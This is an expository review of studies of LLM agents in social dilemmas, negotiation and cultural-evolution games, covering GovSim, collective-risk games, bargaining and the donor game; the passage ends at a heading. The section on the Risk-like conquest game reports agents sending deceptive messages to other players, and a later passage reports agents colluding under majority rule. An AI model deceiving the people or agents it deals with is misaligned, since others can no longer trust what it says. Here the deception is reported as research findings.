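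Most of the 2024 models emptied the lake in the first month or two. GPT-4o and GPT-4-turbo kept the fishery alive for the full 12 months in all five runs, Claude 3 Opus in three and GPT-4 in one. Two other versions of the game, about sheep on a pasture and factories on a river, were harder. GPT-4o had the highest survival rate across all three versions, at 53%. In the fishery, though, its groups left too many fish in the lake and caught only 59% of the sustainable maximum, compared with 91% for GPT-4-turbo's groups.

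Conversation helped the models that could sustain the resource. When the researchers stopped the four best models from talking, overuse rose by about 22%. In most conversations, the agents had agreed on a limit at or below the sustainable level. The only thing enforcing these agreements was the agents' knowledge that everyone would see the next catch.

To test how robust the agreements were, Piatti and colleagues let four GPT-4o agents fish together for three months and then added a fifth that pursued only its own profit. The survival rate across the three versions fell from 53% to 33%. In one of the successful runs, the newcomer adapted in context, taking a large catch at first and then cutting back after the others talked to it.

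Many failures came from poor calculation as much as from greed. When the researchers added a sentence stating how much everyone could take without shrinking the resource, groups lasted four months longer on average. Llama 3 70B went from never sustaining the fishery to sustaining it in every run, but it still failed every time on the pasture.

### Paying the same whatever the risk

A newer experiment tests separately whether models can do the calculation and whether they act on the result. Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, had Grok 4.20, Qwen3-235B, GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite play a collective-risk game, which other researchers had designed to study climate negotiations. Six players start with 40 units each. In each of ten rounds, they contribute 0, 2 or 4 units to a common pool and then see what everyone gave. If the pool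 reaches 120, they keep whatever they have left. Otherwise, a catastrophe wipes out all their savings with probability p.

If the players split the target equally, each contributes 20 units, or 2 a round, and keeps 20. If nobody contributes, each player expects to keep 40(1 − p) units, where p is the risk of losing everything. The two outcomes are equal at p = 1/2. At a risk of 10%, the whole group does better by contributing nothing, because each player expects to keep 36 units instead of 20. At a risk of 90%, each player expects to keep only 4 units if nobody contributes.

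At high risk, a player has no incentive to free-ride if the others contribute exactly their share, since withholding its own share means giving up 20 units for an expected 4. But if nobody else contributes, contributing is pointless, because no player can reach 120 alone. Everyone contributing their share and nobody contributing are therefore both equilibria, and the group has to coordinate on the first, which is better for everyone.

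Six copies of each model played together at 11 levels of risk, from zero to certainty, with ten games at each level:

| Model | Paid per player at zero risk | Games reaching the target | Share of best expected payoff lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.9 | 98% | 26% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 20.0 | 100% | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.0 | 70% | 25% |
| Qwen3-235B | 18.0 | 2% | 57% |
| Grok 4.20 | 37.4 | 100% | 80% |

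All the models except Grok paid roughly 20 units at every level of risk above zero. Human groups playing by the same rules reached the target in half their games at 90% risk and in none at 10%.

Gemini and Grok groups reached the target in every game, but Gemini agents kept 20 units on average and Grok agents only 5, because Grok agents continued to contribute after their group had reached the target. Qwen agents contributed 2 units in each of the first nine rounds and then usually nothing in the tenth. Their groups would have reached the target in every game if each agent had repeated its ninth-round contribution in the tenth.

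Extreme caution might justify paying 20 units even at low risk, but it can't explain paying at zero risk, when the payment protects nothing and benefits nobody. The prompt's wording might explain it, since the group "must" reach the target and the player has no stated goal. Huynh and colleagues tried neutral wording, which changed little. Then they added that "the only thing that matters to you is your own final cash payoff". At zero risk, Claude's payment fell to 0.3 units, Gemini's to 1.4 and Qwen's to 4.8, while Grok still paid 36.7. Much of the apparent generosity therefore depended on the lack of a stated goal.

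Even with that goal, Claude and Gemini paid about 20 units at both 10% and 90% risk. Only GPT-5.6 Luna adjusted its payment to the risk, as the more profitable strategy requires, from 7.7 units at 10% to 20.1 at 90%. When asked separately under the original prompt, Claude, Gemini and Luna mostly identified the more profitable strategy at each level of risk, but they played the same way at every level. GPT-4 had similarly predicted its co-player's moves in the Battle of the Sexes without acting on the predictions.

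The researchers also had each model play with five programs that followed fixed rules. The group can't reach the target if the programs never contribute, and it reaches the target without the model's help if they always contribute 4. The best response in both cases is to contribute nothing, but no model did this. The models played perfectly in only 186 of 1,000 games, and in all of those the best play was the equal split.

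Despite the paper's title, the agents did respond to their co-players. For every model except Grok, the type of co-player explained 69% to 92% of the variation in payments, and risk explained at most 5%. Risk would have explained half of the variation for a player that always chose the best response. Some early payments are defensible because an agent has to find out what its co-players are like, but it has no such reason to pay once the result is settled. Claude, Gemini and Luna almost stopped paying then, but when playing with programs that never contributed, Qwen wasted another 12 units and Grok another 11. The prompt did not show the running total, so some of the waste may be due to addition errors.

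Groups that succeeded with copies of one model sometimes failed when models were mixed. Gemini's groups reached the target of 120 units exactly, which left no margin for a missed payment. When one Qwen agent replaced a Gemini agent, they reached the target in only 11 of 30 games, usually because Qwen skipped the last payment. At 90% risk, skipping it saves Qwen 2 units but cuts its own expected payoff from 20 to 2.2. Groups of Claude agents could absorb the shortfall because they paid slightly more than their share. Luna took advantage of generous partners, paying only 10.5 units when grouped with five Grok agents.

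Huynh and colleagues also used these payoffs to simulate selection, with agents copying the models that earned more. Within a game, the agent that pays least keeps most, because a catastrophe would hit all six equally. In a population of six agents, selection therefore favoured Qwen, and at 90% risk the success rate was 47%, compared with 76% for models picked at random. In a population of 30, agents also compared themselves with members of other groups, and selection favoured Gemini at moderate and high risk. These results depend on the payoffs under one prompt, but they show that the same behaviour can spread or die out when agents are compared with different groups of agents.

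### Why a steady average is weak evidence

A group's average cooperation rate doesn't show whether its members adapt to one another. If 30% of a group cooperates in every round, three members in ten might always cooperate while the rest never do, or each member might cooperate at random 30% of the time. The members might also be responding to one another, with cooperation growing in one part of the group as it collapses in another. They adapt only in this last case. A falling average is ambiguous too, since different rules can produce the same decline.

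In *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents*, Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues (2026) used LLM agents to repeat an experiment in which hundreds of people had played the Prisoner's Dilemma on a network. This let them compare the agents' decisions with those of individual people. Each player chose one move per round, which applied to all its neighbours. Mutual cooperation with a neighbour earned a player 7 points, defecting against a cooperating neighbour earned 10, and any other outcome earned nothing. One network was a grid of 625 players with four neighbours each, and another had 604 players with between 2 and 16 neighbours each.

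The researchers compared nine open models and chose Llama 4 for the main analysis because its average was closest to the human one. The averages are therefore similar partly because of this choice. But Llama 4 also reproduced the general shape of the human curve, in which cooperation fell early and then levelled off.

On the grid, people differed more from one another than Llama 4's agents did. People cooperated in 37% of rounds on average, with a standard deviation of 17 percentage points between players, while the agents averaged 29%, with a standard deviation of 7 points. The difference in spread was small on the uneven network, but large again when the researchers reshuffled players' neighbours every round.

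The agents also followed different rules from people. People's chance of cooperating changed roughly linearly with the share of neighbours who had just cooperated. The agents' responses were often steeper and less regular, and on the grid, after an agent had defected, the slope had the opposite sign to the human one. Replacing a fifth of the agents with players that chose at random brought the spread closer to the human one in most conditions, but the agents' rules still didn't match people's.

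Llama 4's agents did react to their neighbours, so fixed habits don't explain the steady average. But it is risky to use that average to predict what would happen after a change, because two populations with the same cooperation rate may react quite differently to a new free-rider if their members follow different rules. The experiments that added a greedy newcomer to GovSim and a Qwen agent to a group of Gemini agents are better tests of adaptation, because they change the co-players and measure how the others respond.

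### Teams with a common enemy

Competition between groups might strengthen cooperation within them. A theory about human evolution holds that repeated dealings and rivalry between groups reliably sustain cooperation only in combination. Tonini and Galke (2025), in *Super-additive Cooperation in Language Model Agents*, tested this theory on three small open models. Six copies of a model played repeated Prisoner's Dilemma matches, which either player could leave early. The first condition had no teams. In the second, two teams of three played only against each other. In the third, agents had teams but played everyone, including their team-mates.

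| Model | Repetition only | Rivalry only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B | 22% | 23% | 32% |
| Phi-4 reasoning | 21% | 13% | 43% |
| Cogito 14B | 50% | 59% | 55% |

Qwen and Phi cooperated most when both conditions were present, mainly because they cooperated with team-mates. Repetition alone did little to raise cooperation in either model. Phi's cooperation tended to decline over the rounds, and Qwen's stayed near zero in most of them. Cogito did not fit the theory, and it also answered questions about the game less accurately than the other two.

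The instructions could explain this result more simply than rivalry does. Agents without teams were told to get the highest personal score, while agents in the combined condition were told to get the highest personal and group scores. Between team-mates, mutual cooperation earned the team 6 points, one defection 5 and mutual defection 2. An agent aiming for a high group score should therefore always cooperate with a team-mate, whether or not there is a rival team. The rivalry-only condition could not show this effect because team-mates never met in it.

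First-round cooperation also rose in the combined condition, from 27% to 39% for Qwen and from 29% to 43% for Phi, even though agents did not know whom they were facing. But two of each agent's five opponents were team-mates, so cooperating with an unknown opponent also made more sense in that condition. Testing a team-score instruction without a rival team would separate the two explanations.

### Alliances in a game with one winner

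Alliances are harder to sustain when the allies must eventually compete. Cicero, which Bakhtin and colleagues described in *Science* in 2022, combined a language model with strategic planning. It played Diplomacy, a board game of alliances and betrayals, at a human level.

*Cooperate to Compete* (O'Neill, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) introduces a simpler conquest game based on Risk, with more emphasis on negotiation. Four players fight over 12 territories, and a player wins by capturing two secretly assigned regions. Players see only the territories they hold or border. Once a turn, a player can open a private conversation of up to eight messages with one opponent. They can promise each other peace, information or troops, but these promises aren't binding. The rules allow two players to ally against a third, which is collusion in the ordinary sense.

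The agents ran on six models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.2 and two versions of Grok 4.1 Fast. Over the same 82 starting positions, people won 41.5% of games against three agents, Gemini 3.1 Pro won 44.6%, and agents assigned at random from the six models won 22%. The randomly assigned agents reached a deal in 94% of their negotiations and promised troops about six times as often per deal as people did. They kept 70% of their agreements and people kept 65%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Judging by the reasoning the agents wrote before acting, they sent a deceptive message in 20% of negotiations, and Gemini 3.1 Pro did so in 31%.

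O'Neill and colleagues then changed one player's instructions at a time over 162 starting positions. Barring the player from negotiating cut its win rate from 22% to 12%, so negotiation helped it win. Telling it to deal with only one opponent raised the share of agreements it kept from 71% to 77%. Repeated dealings with the same partner may have made the player more reliable, or it may have made fewer conflicting promises.

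Telling the player to deceive when necessary raised its win rate to 33%, although it kept fewer of its agreements. Each game has only one winner, so this gain came at the other players' expense, and four players with the same instruction could not average more than 25% each. Telling the player to bargain harder raised its win rate to 31%, and it still closed 95% of its deals. Its opponents' willingness to agree thus lowered their own chances of winning, and the closing rate shows no sign that they learned to refuse.

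## Buyers and sellers bargain over many episodes

The price two agents agree on divides their joint gain but doesn't change its size. A buyer who learns over ten episodes to pay 60 instead of 80 gains 20 at the seller's expense. Experience can raise the joint gain in this game only by helping the pair close deals they would otherwise miss, or by stopping them from trading when the good costs the seller more than it is worth to the buyer.

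Contracts with several terms give buyers and sellers more ways to both gain. If the buyer cares most about fast delivery and the seller about a large order, each can concede what matters less to it. Agents might learn to find such exchanges, but most bargaining studies measure how much one side gains, so readers often have to infer the effect on the pair from how often it reaches a deal.

### Advice from a critic

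*Improving Language Model Negotiation with Self-Play and In-Context Learning from AI Feedback* (Fu, Peng and colleagues, 2023) reports an early test of learning between negotiations. One model played the buyer and another the seller, and they haggled over the price of one item. A third model, the critic, then gave one of the players three suggestions for getting a better price. That player started the next game with the earlier dialogue and the advice in its prompt, so all its learning happened in context.

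Only some of the 2023 models got better prices this way. Weaker ones misunderstood the rules or couldn't use the advice, and Claude Instant had more difficulty improving as a buyer than as a seller. Over several rounds, the stronger models kept improving their prices but became more likely to end a game without a deal.

A higher price raises the seller's average gain, but a lower deal rate reduces it. Suppose, for illustration, that the surplus is 10, and coaching raises the seller's share of each sale from 5 to 6 but lowers the deal rate from 95% to 80%. The seller's average gain rises only from 4.75 to 4.8, while the buyer's falls from 4.75 to 3.2 and the pair's total falls from 9.5 to 8. A better price on completed sales is therefore weak evidence of better bargaining.

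### Simulating the co-player before each offer

In *Scaling Inference-Time Computation via Opponent Simulation*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) first checked whether a newer model learns without a critic. In their game, the seller's cost is 43 and the buyer's budget is 63, and neither side knows the other's figure. They have up to ten turns to agree. Before each new episode, the agent receives a prompt that lists the earlier prices and its own rewards, with an instruction to reflect on them and improve.

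Two copies of Gemini 2.5 Flash bargained for 20 episodes under each of 49 pairings of instructions, which told them to be, for example, cunning, fair or emotional. In most pairings, an agent earned about as much in the last five episodes as in the first five. The researchers conclude that models may fail to adapt even when asked to. But both agents had a record of the earlier episodes, and their gains from a sale always added up to 20. If both learned equally well, their improvements could cancel out and leave the average price unchanged.

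No set of instructions was best against all the others either. Liu and colleagues also prove that no fixed policy can be best against every possible co-player. Their proof uses a co-player that accepts a deal only if it receives a particular message, the one the agent is least likely to send. Such a co-player is artificial, but the same problem arises with ordinary ones, since a firm opening offer may work on an eager seller and drive away a proud one.

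Their method for adapting to a particular co-player is based on fictitious play, a learning rule from 1951. A player using this rule counts how often its co-player has chosen each action and then picks the best reply to those frequencies. A smoothed version adds some randomness, which makes average regret approach zero whatever the co-player does. Counting is useless in conversation, however, because hardly any message occurs twice, and no program can search every possible reply. The researchers therefore replace both steps with calls to a language model. At each of its turns, the agent does the following:

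1. It summarises the earlier episodes, thinks of five strategies, such as tit-for-tat or an even split, and writes an offer and a message for each.
2. A second model reads the same history, summarises how the co-player tends to behave and takes over its role. If it is unsure how the co-player would reply, it assumes the reply that is best for the agent, which encourages the agent to try new offers.
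3. The agent and this imitation play out the rest of the episode once for each candidate offer.
4. The agent sends the offer that earned it the most in simulation.

The weights of both models stay fixed. The simulation also stops at the end of the current episode, so the method, much like the regret formula, leaves out effects on later episodes. It can predict that a seller will refuse an insulting offer, but it can't account for the fact that a buyer who pays 60 in this episode may face a demand for 60 in the next.

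Liu and colleagues compared opponent simulation with several simpler uses of the same models. The first two were the plain model and the model with extended reasoning. In the third, an evaluator picked one of five offers without any simulation. In the fourth, the model generated the whole imagined exchange in a single long response. The fifth kept the simulation but drew the five offers independently instead of brainstorming strategies. They tested these methods with Claude Sonnet 4, Qwen3 and Llama 3.3, each in four roles against Gemini 2.5 Flash. Opponent simulation improved on the plain model more than the other methods did in 11 of the 12 cases.

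Some of these wins were very small. As a seller, Qwen gained almost as much from the evaluator alone, and Claude did about equally well with or without brainstorming. As a buyer, though, Qwen gained more than twice as much from simulation as from the evaluator. Extended reasoning by itself sometimes made the results worse, so producing more text doesn't by itself explain the benefit.

Opponent simulation also showed the largest and most consistent gains over successive episodes, and there is direct evidence that learning about the co-player contributed to them. As the history grew, the offer that did best in simulation more often matched the offer that would have done best against the real co-player. The method still performed well when the co-player's cost or budget changed every episode, so the agent was learning more than a fixed cost or budget.

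It also beat agents using three earlier methods of learning from experience, including the critic from 2023, but it uses a lot of computation. With Gemini, choosing among four candidate offers achieved nearly all of the available improvement but used about 11 times as many tokens as the plain model.

In the price game, the agent's higher reward must come from closing more deals or from taking more of the same 20. The paper gives no deal rates that would distinguish the two, so it is unclear whether the pair gained anything. A second game is more informative because the terms of a trade affect the pair's total gain. One agent holds 25 units of a good worth 0.5 per unit to it and 5 units of another worth 2.5. The other agent's holdings and values are the reverse.

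If the agents swap 25 units for 25, each gains 50 and the pair gains 100. A very tough bargainer could instead get all 25 of the co-player's spare units for only 5 of its own. It would then gain 60 and its co-player nothing, so the pair would gain 40 less than from the even swap. In the experiment, the joint total was highest when both agents used opponent simulation. The method can therefore raise the joint gain when a larger one is available, even though each agent chooses its offers only to benefit itself.

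### How much of the surplus current models capture

In a simple price game, most current models already close nearly every deal that could benefit both sides, so experience can add little. Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, measured efficiency in a harder setting, where a buyer and a seller had to agree on both a quantity and a total payment. Each unit cost the seller 30 to make, and the buyer could resell it for 60. Demand averaged either 80 or 40 units, and only the buyer knew which. The quantity determines the surplus, because too small an order misses profitable sales and too large an order leaves the buyer with worthless stock. The payment divides that surplus between the buyer and the seller.

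Nine models bargained against copies of themselves, with up to ten rounds to reach agreement. In the equilibrium used for comparison, the two sides settle after 1.25 rounds on average.

| Models | Rounds | Efficiency | Efficiency with delay costed | Contracts that lose one side money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagship: GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Qwen3-Max | 3.25 | 98.9% | 65.3% | 0.0% |
| Mid-tier: GPT-5 mini, Gemini 3 Flash, Qwen3-32B | 2.93 | 96.4% | 68.0% | 0.6% |
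| Baseline: GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Qwen2.5-14B | 2.75 | 91.0% | 65.4% | 19.2% |

Across all nine models, failed deals account for only about a quarter of the lost surplus. Nearly two-thirds comes from contracts that are profitable for both sides but specify the wrong quantity. The rest comes from contracts that lose money for one party. GPT-4o mini and Qwen2.5-14B, older models with no reasoning mode, signed most of these. In over a third of GPT-4o mini's negotiations, one side accepted a loss, although the prompt included instructions for both to refuse any loss.

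The flagship models lose their lead when later profits are worth less. Each prompt gave both sides a discount factor, the fraction of a profit's value that remains after each extra round. A profit of 100 agreed in the third round counts as 81 with a factor of 0.9, but only 16 with a factor of 0.4. The flagship models found better contracts but took longer to agree on them. Qwen3-Max, the slowest model, fell from 98.7% efficiency to 50.8%, while GPT-5.2 retained 76.9%.

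These discounted figures probably overstate the loss from delay. A round between two programs takes seconds, and few companies would lose a tenth of a contract's value in that time. Liang and Xu treat the figures as a stress test for cases where waiting is expensive. It could be if, for instance, a manager had to approve every offer.

The flagship models differed much more in how they divided the surplus. When models bargained with copies of themselves, Qwen3-Max buyers took 91% of it, Gemini 3 Pro buyers 54% and GPT-5.2 buyers 38%. The stated discount factors mattered more than anything else the researchers varied. Across all models, buyers took about 71% when the prompt made them the more patient side and about 40% when it made the seller much more patient. The equilibrium shares are about 91% and 13%, so the models divided the surplus more evenly than in equilibrium in both cases.

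When a stronger model bargained with a weaker one, the stronger model received more of the surplus, but efficiency was about the same as when each model faced itself. GPT-5 mini received 35% of the surplus when it bought from GPT-5.2, while GPT-5.2 received 52% when it bought from GPT-5 mini. The stronger model gained what the weaker one lost, as in Project Deal, Anthropic's marketplace for real goods.

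When models from different companies bargained, capability didn't predict which one would get more of the surplus. Qwen3-Max was almost perfectly efficient when it bargained with itself, but it kept only 27% of the surplus on average when it sold to flagship models from OpenAI or Google. Each negotiation was separate, so these results can't show whether Qwen would hold out for more after losing a few times.

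### Beliefs that don't improve

An agent could do better within a single negotiation by working out how far the co-player will go. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing LLM Negotiation Agents Beyond Deal Rate*, built a test called TERMS-Bench to see whether agents do this. The co-player is a program rather than a second language model, and the researchers know its exact limit price, urgency and bargaining stance. GPT-5.2 puts the program's moves into words but can't affect its prices or decisions. Each of 13 models played 1,800 negotiations. In a third of these, no price could suit both sides, and the agents almost never agreed to a deal in those cases.

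All the models except GPT-4o mini closed at least 95% of the feasible deals. Because they bargained only over price, they could create little more surplus, and differed mainly in how much they kept. Claude Opus 4.6 took an average of 69% of the available surplus and Doubao Seed 2.0 Pro took 52%, although Doubao closed slightly more deals. GPT-4o mini closed 52% of feasible deals and took 19% of the surplus. A three-line rule that always concedes 30% of the remaining distance to its limit took 39% of the surplus.

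In every round, the agents also reported what they believed about the co-player's limit, urgency and stance. For every frontier model, the combined error in these beliefs stayed flat or grew over the ten rounds, even though the co-player's offers and messages should have reduced it. Most of the error concerned stance, however, which is probably less useful than the limit for setting a price. An agent's reported beliefs may also differ from whatever drives its offers. The result is still a poor sign for learning over many episodes, since an agent that learns nothing from ten rounds has little to carry into later episodes.

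Zhang and colleagues then tested whether more accurate beliefs would increase the agents' earnings. They calculated the exact probabilities that a perfect observer would assign to the co-player's characteristics and gave them to the agents. This closed only 1% of the gap between Claude Opus 4.7's earnings and those of a near-optimal policy for the same program. It closed 18% of the gap for Opus 4.6 and Grok 4.20, while GPT-4o mini did worse with the probabilities than without them.

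Telling the agents the true limit, urgency and stance had a much larger effect. Opus 4.7 then earned slightly more than the reference policy, which is possible because the researchers calculated that policy on a simplified range of prices. So Opus 4.7 can exploit a limit it knows for certain, but it has difficulty deciding what to offer when several limits are plausible, as is usual in real bargaining.

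The co-player was a program whose tone gave honest clues to its stance in some versions and revealed little in others. All 13 models earned less when it gave clues, by up to 6 percentage points of the surplus. Friendly messages appeared to make them concede too much.

The researchers also ran negotiations in chains, where cash and beliefs about suppliers carried over from one negotiation to the next and every round incurred a charge. Five of the seven models they tested, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5, completed every chain without going bankrupt and ended with $380 to $443 on average. GPT-4o mini ended with about $21 and went bankrupt in half its chains. A growing balance isn't evidence of learning, because a merchant that makes the same profit every time also gets steadily richer.

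### Knowing the co-player's wishes and giving way to them

In a negotiation over price alone, the seller obviously wants a higher price and the buyer a lower one. Knowing the other side's priorities should matter more when there are many terms to trade. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) had two copies of Qwen3-235B negotiate the sale of a car with ten terms, including the price, model, colour, warranty and delivery date. They drew each side's priorities at random and gave one side, both or neither a ranked list of what the other wanted. They ran 100 negotiations per condition. A score of 0 means that the deal is worth the same to an agent as walking away, and a score of 1 means that the agent got its ideal contract.

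| Who knows the other's priorities | Buyer's score | Seller's score | No deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.650 | 0.446 | 13% |
| Buyer only | 0.666 | 0.440 | 12% |
| Seller only | 0.719 | 0.402 | 22% |
| Both | 0.729 | 0.419 | 14% |

Informing the seller helped the buyer. The seller's own score fell by 0.044, which is small enough to be chance, but we would expect a seller who used the information well to score higher. Informing the buyer changed very little.

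The agents had understood the lists, and by the middle of the negotiation informed agents identified the co-player's main priorities in their written reasoning with about 70% accuracy or higher. Sellers then moved their offers towards what they thought the buyer wanted and asked for little in return. They often gave up their preferred model or interior, yet the final price was on average within $1,000 of the price in negotiations where the buyer conceded instead. For sedans, the first price either side mentioned predicted the final price far better than how much the two sides cared about price.

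GPT-4 showed a similar gap between prediction and action in the Battle of the Sexes, but here the gap favors the co-player. An agent that is inclined to please will use what it knows about its co-player's preferences to satisfy them more accurately.

The pair did slightly better when both sides were informed. Their combined score rose from 1.096 to 1.148, and their deals moved closer to the efficient frontier, the set of contracts where one side can gain only if the other loses. If these scores cover only completed deals, as they do in the paper's follow-up experiment, they need to be multiplied by the deal rate to account for failed negotiations. That gives a combined 0.95 with no information, 0.99 when both sides are informed and 0.87 when only the seller is. The last figure depends on a rise in failures from 13 to 22 in 100, which could be partly luck.

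Cosentino and colleagues tried to fix the problem by making both agents state, before every offer, what they would give and what they wanted for it. Among informed pairs, failed negotiations rose from 13% to 20%, and the deals came no closer to the frontier. Each proposal made sense by itself, but the two agents' proposals often clashed. The format structured each exchange but didn't give the agents a plan for several turns. Opponent simulation, which evaluates an offer by playing out the replies, is an attempt at such a plan, but it was tested with different games and models, so nobody has shown that it would prevent this failure.

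### Good deals that nobody proposes

*Vetoes and missed agreements in language-model bargaining* (Ali, 2026) examines what happened before an agent refused a deal. Three copies of a model each represented a group and tried to get it the highest payoff. One asked for a plan, another chose the only plan to put to a vote, and all three voted. If any of them voted no, every group received its fallback payoff.

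In one game the fallback was 41 points for the proposer's group and 42 for each of the others. The second representative asked for a plan paying the three groups 51, 58 and 60, but the proposer offered one paying 77, 33 and 71. The second representative voted no because its group would have lost nine points, and everyone got the fallback. The proposer could have offered a plan paying 57, 47 and 50, which would have given its own group more than the requested plan and every group more than the fallback.

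This was typical. Qwen3-Next-80B played 60 games in which the representative facing a loss always asked for a plan that would benefit all three groups. Only 6 ended with such a plan, although the proposer was given every payoff and the rule that a plan needed three yes votes. When a second copy of the proposer was also given the number of groups that would gain from each plan, the number rose to 31. Across both versions, the voters passed all 37 offers that helped everyone, and the representative whose group stood to lose vetoed all 83 others.

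The missed agreements therefore came from the proposer, which failed to work out from the visible payoffs how the others would vote. Even with the counts, it did little better than chance. Two of the four plans helped everyone, so a random choice would have found one of them half the time. Always adopting the requested plan would have succeeded in all 60 games. Each game allowed only one offer, so the proposer couldn't learn from a veto, and a second attempt might have saved many of the deals.

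Removing the veto produced more agreements that hurt one group. In an earlier experiment with GPT-4.1, Ali compared unanimity with majority rule in 12 games where the groups' interests clashed, each played twice. Under majority rule, 15 of 24 offers passed, and all 15 left one group worse off than the fallback, with two representatives in effect colluding against the third. Under unanimity, only 2 of 24 passed, and both helped every group. A high agreement rate can therefore mean that two parties have become better at outvoting the third.

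### Training a buyer by reinforcement learning

All the agents so far had fixed weights, but Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a buyer in *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*. (They are a different group from the one that developed opponent simulation.) The buyer, a Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters, haggled over 802 real Amazon products with a seller that ran on the same model but didn't learn. A program stopped the seller from selling below its cost, so the buyer couldn't profit from that mistake.

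The reward for a completed purchase was

R = (B − P) / |B − C|,

where B is the buyer's budget, C the seller's cost and P the final price. With a budget of 50 and a cost of 30, paying 45 earns a reward of 0.25 and paying 33 earns 0.85. Ending without a deal earns zero. If the cost is above the budget, any purchase earns a negative reward, and a buyer that offers more than its budget gets −1 at once. The training algorithm judges each attempt against others in the same group.

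During training, the buyer went through four phases. At first, it opened with offers close to its whole budget. Over the first 12 rounds, it learned that low opening offers led to low prices and cut its first offer sharply. Between about rounds 12 and 20, its opening offers became so low that many negotiations ended in deadlock. Its average reward stalled because the growing number of deadlocks, which earned zero reward, offset the gains from a few excellent bargains. The buyer then learned to make concessions and argue for its price, and its reward climbed again until about round 60.

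Liu and colleagues report that the trained buyer took a larger share of the surplus than models over ten times its size. It also did well against stronger sellers it had not encountered in training and against sellers instructed to be hostile. But the buyer learned from many separate negotiations, and this training did not teach it to remember a particular seller or protect a relationship.

The buyer's reward also doesn't measure whether the pair did better. When a deal is possible, the buyer's average reward is roughly its deal rate multiplied by its share of the surplus, while the pair's efficiency depends only on the deal rate. Suppose a buyer closes every deal and takes 25% of the surplus, but after training it closes 60% of deals and takes 85%. Its average reward about doubles, from 0.25 to 0.51, but the pair loses 40% of the surplus it used to share. The deadlock phase was a milder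 version of this, in which the buyer first took more surplus per deal and then both agents made fewer deals.

According to the researchers, the buyer recovered from the deadlock and kept a high deal rate. If so, the pair lost little from training in the end, but it did not necessarily gain. Untrained models already tend to put agreement ahead of price, so they miss few feasible deals, and training could add few more. Most of the trained buyer's extra surplus must therefore have come from the seller.

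Training may have created some value in cases where no deal should happen. The researchers found that untrained buyers sometimes exceeded their budgets to complete a purchase. If a product costs the seller 60 and is worth 50 to the buyer, a sale loses the two sides 10 in total, however they divide the loss. A buyer that learns to refuse such a sale prevents that joint loss as well as protecting itself.

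Because the seller's weights were fixed, the results may not hold in a market where both sides train. The buyer's low opening offers worked because the seller eventually lowered its price. A seller trained against this buyer might learn to expect low offers and hold its price, and the two could return to the deadlock that training the buyer alone had overcome. Similarly, agents in social dilemmas can both learn to defect when reinforcement learning trains each for its own reward.

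## Strategies are passed on over generations

The buyer trained by Liu, Chen and colleagues learned from its own negotiations. People who run agents can also copy one another. A firm whose purchasing agent does badly may switch to another model or borrow the prompt of an agent that does well. Researchers simulate this kind of selection by running a population of agents for many generations and letting the successful ones pass on their strategies.

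### The donor game

Agents that never meet again can't reward or punish each other, as players in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma can. But if other agents learn how an agent behaved, they may help it because it helped someone else. This is called indirect reciprocity, and it depends on reputation.

The usual test is the donor game, in which a donor can pay a cost c to give a recipient a larger benefit b. Suppose that agents alternate between the two roles, and that donors refuse to help anyone who has ever refused. With continuation probability δ, a donor who always gives expects

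−c + δb − δ²c + δ³b − … = (δb − c)/(1 − δ²).

A donor who refuses to give receives nothing from then on, so giving is worthwhile if δ is at least c/b. If the recipient gets twice what the donor gives, the threshold is 1/2.

Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Talk, Judge, Cooperate*, prove that this equilibrium exists when everyone sees every donation or hears a public report from each recipient. If only the donor and the recipient know what happened, the only equilibrium is for nobody to give. They tested eight models, most of them from 2025, in a version of the game with no fixed end. Without public reports, six of the eight never gave anything. When recipients could broadcast a comment on the donor, cooperation ranged from 60% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite to 100% for DeepSeek-V3.1 in its reasoning mode. With a fixed number of rounds, the reasoning models mostly refused to give even with public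 comments, as the theory predicts. The experiment shows that recent models can start indirect reciprocity, but it provides little evidence of how long it lasts because each agent made only four decisions in the open-ended version.

### Twelve donors over ten generations

Vallinder and Hughes (2024), in *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, studied cooperation over generations of agents, using the 2024 models Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Flash and GPT-4o. Twelve copies of one model start with 10 units each, and each writes a one-sentence strategy. They then play 12 rounds, without knowing how many there will be. In each round, half the agents are donors. A donor may give away any part of what it holds, and its recipient gets twice that amount. The donors then become recipients. A donor sees what its recipient last gave and to whom, what that second agent had given in the round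 before, and so on for up to three steps.

When the game ends, the six richest agents survive. Six newcomers read the survivors' strategies and scores and are told to modify this advice to create their own strategies. The twelve then play again. This continues for ten generations.

Vallinder and Hughes designed the pairings so that no two agents would meet twice. The design as described can't fully achieve this, because all agents swap roles every round, which leaves each with only six possible partners. Any repeat meetings probably matter little, since the prompt gives a donor no record of its earlier dealings with the recipient.

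If every donor gives everything, each recipient holds 30 units after round 1, its own 10 plus a gift of 10 that is doubled to 20. In round 2 these recipients become the donors, and their gifts of 30 are doubled to 60. The amount each recipient holds doubles again in every later round and reaches 30 × 2¹¹ = 61,440 after round 12. Half the agents then hold this amount and the other half hold nothing, so the maximum average is 30,720. If nobody gives, the average stays at 10.

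Because the gains compound, small differences in generosity produce large differences in this average. The average would end at about 394 units if all donors always gave half of what they held, and at about 931 if they always gave 60%.

Claude's average holdings rose over the generations. Gemini's showed no reliable trend, and in several runs cooperation improved for a while and then fell sharply. GPT-4o's holdings fell in all five runs, but they started so low that the absolute change was tiny.

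Even Claude succeeded in only three of its five runs. In those three, first-generation agents gave away 50%, 53% and 54% of their holdings on average, compared with 44% and 47% in the two failures. Vallinder and Hughes suggest that a society needs some minimum of initial cooperation to avoid sliding into mutual defection. That would resemble the minimum share of tit-for-tat players needed for cooperation to spread in the Prisoner's Dilemma. But five runs are weak evidence for such a threshold, because even if initial generosity made no difference, the two failures would be the two least generous runs one time in ten.

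### What the strategies reward

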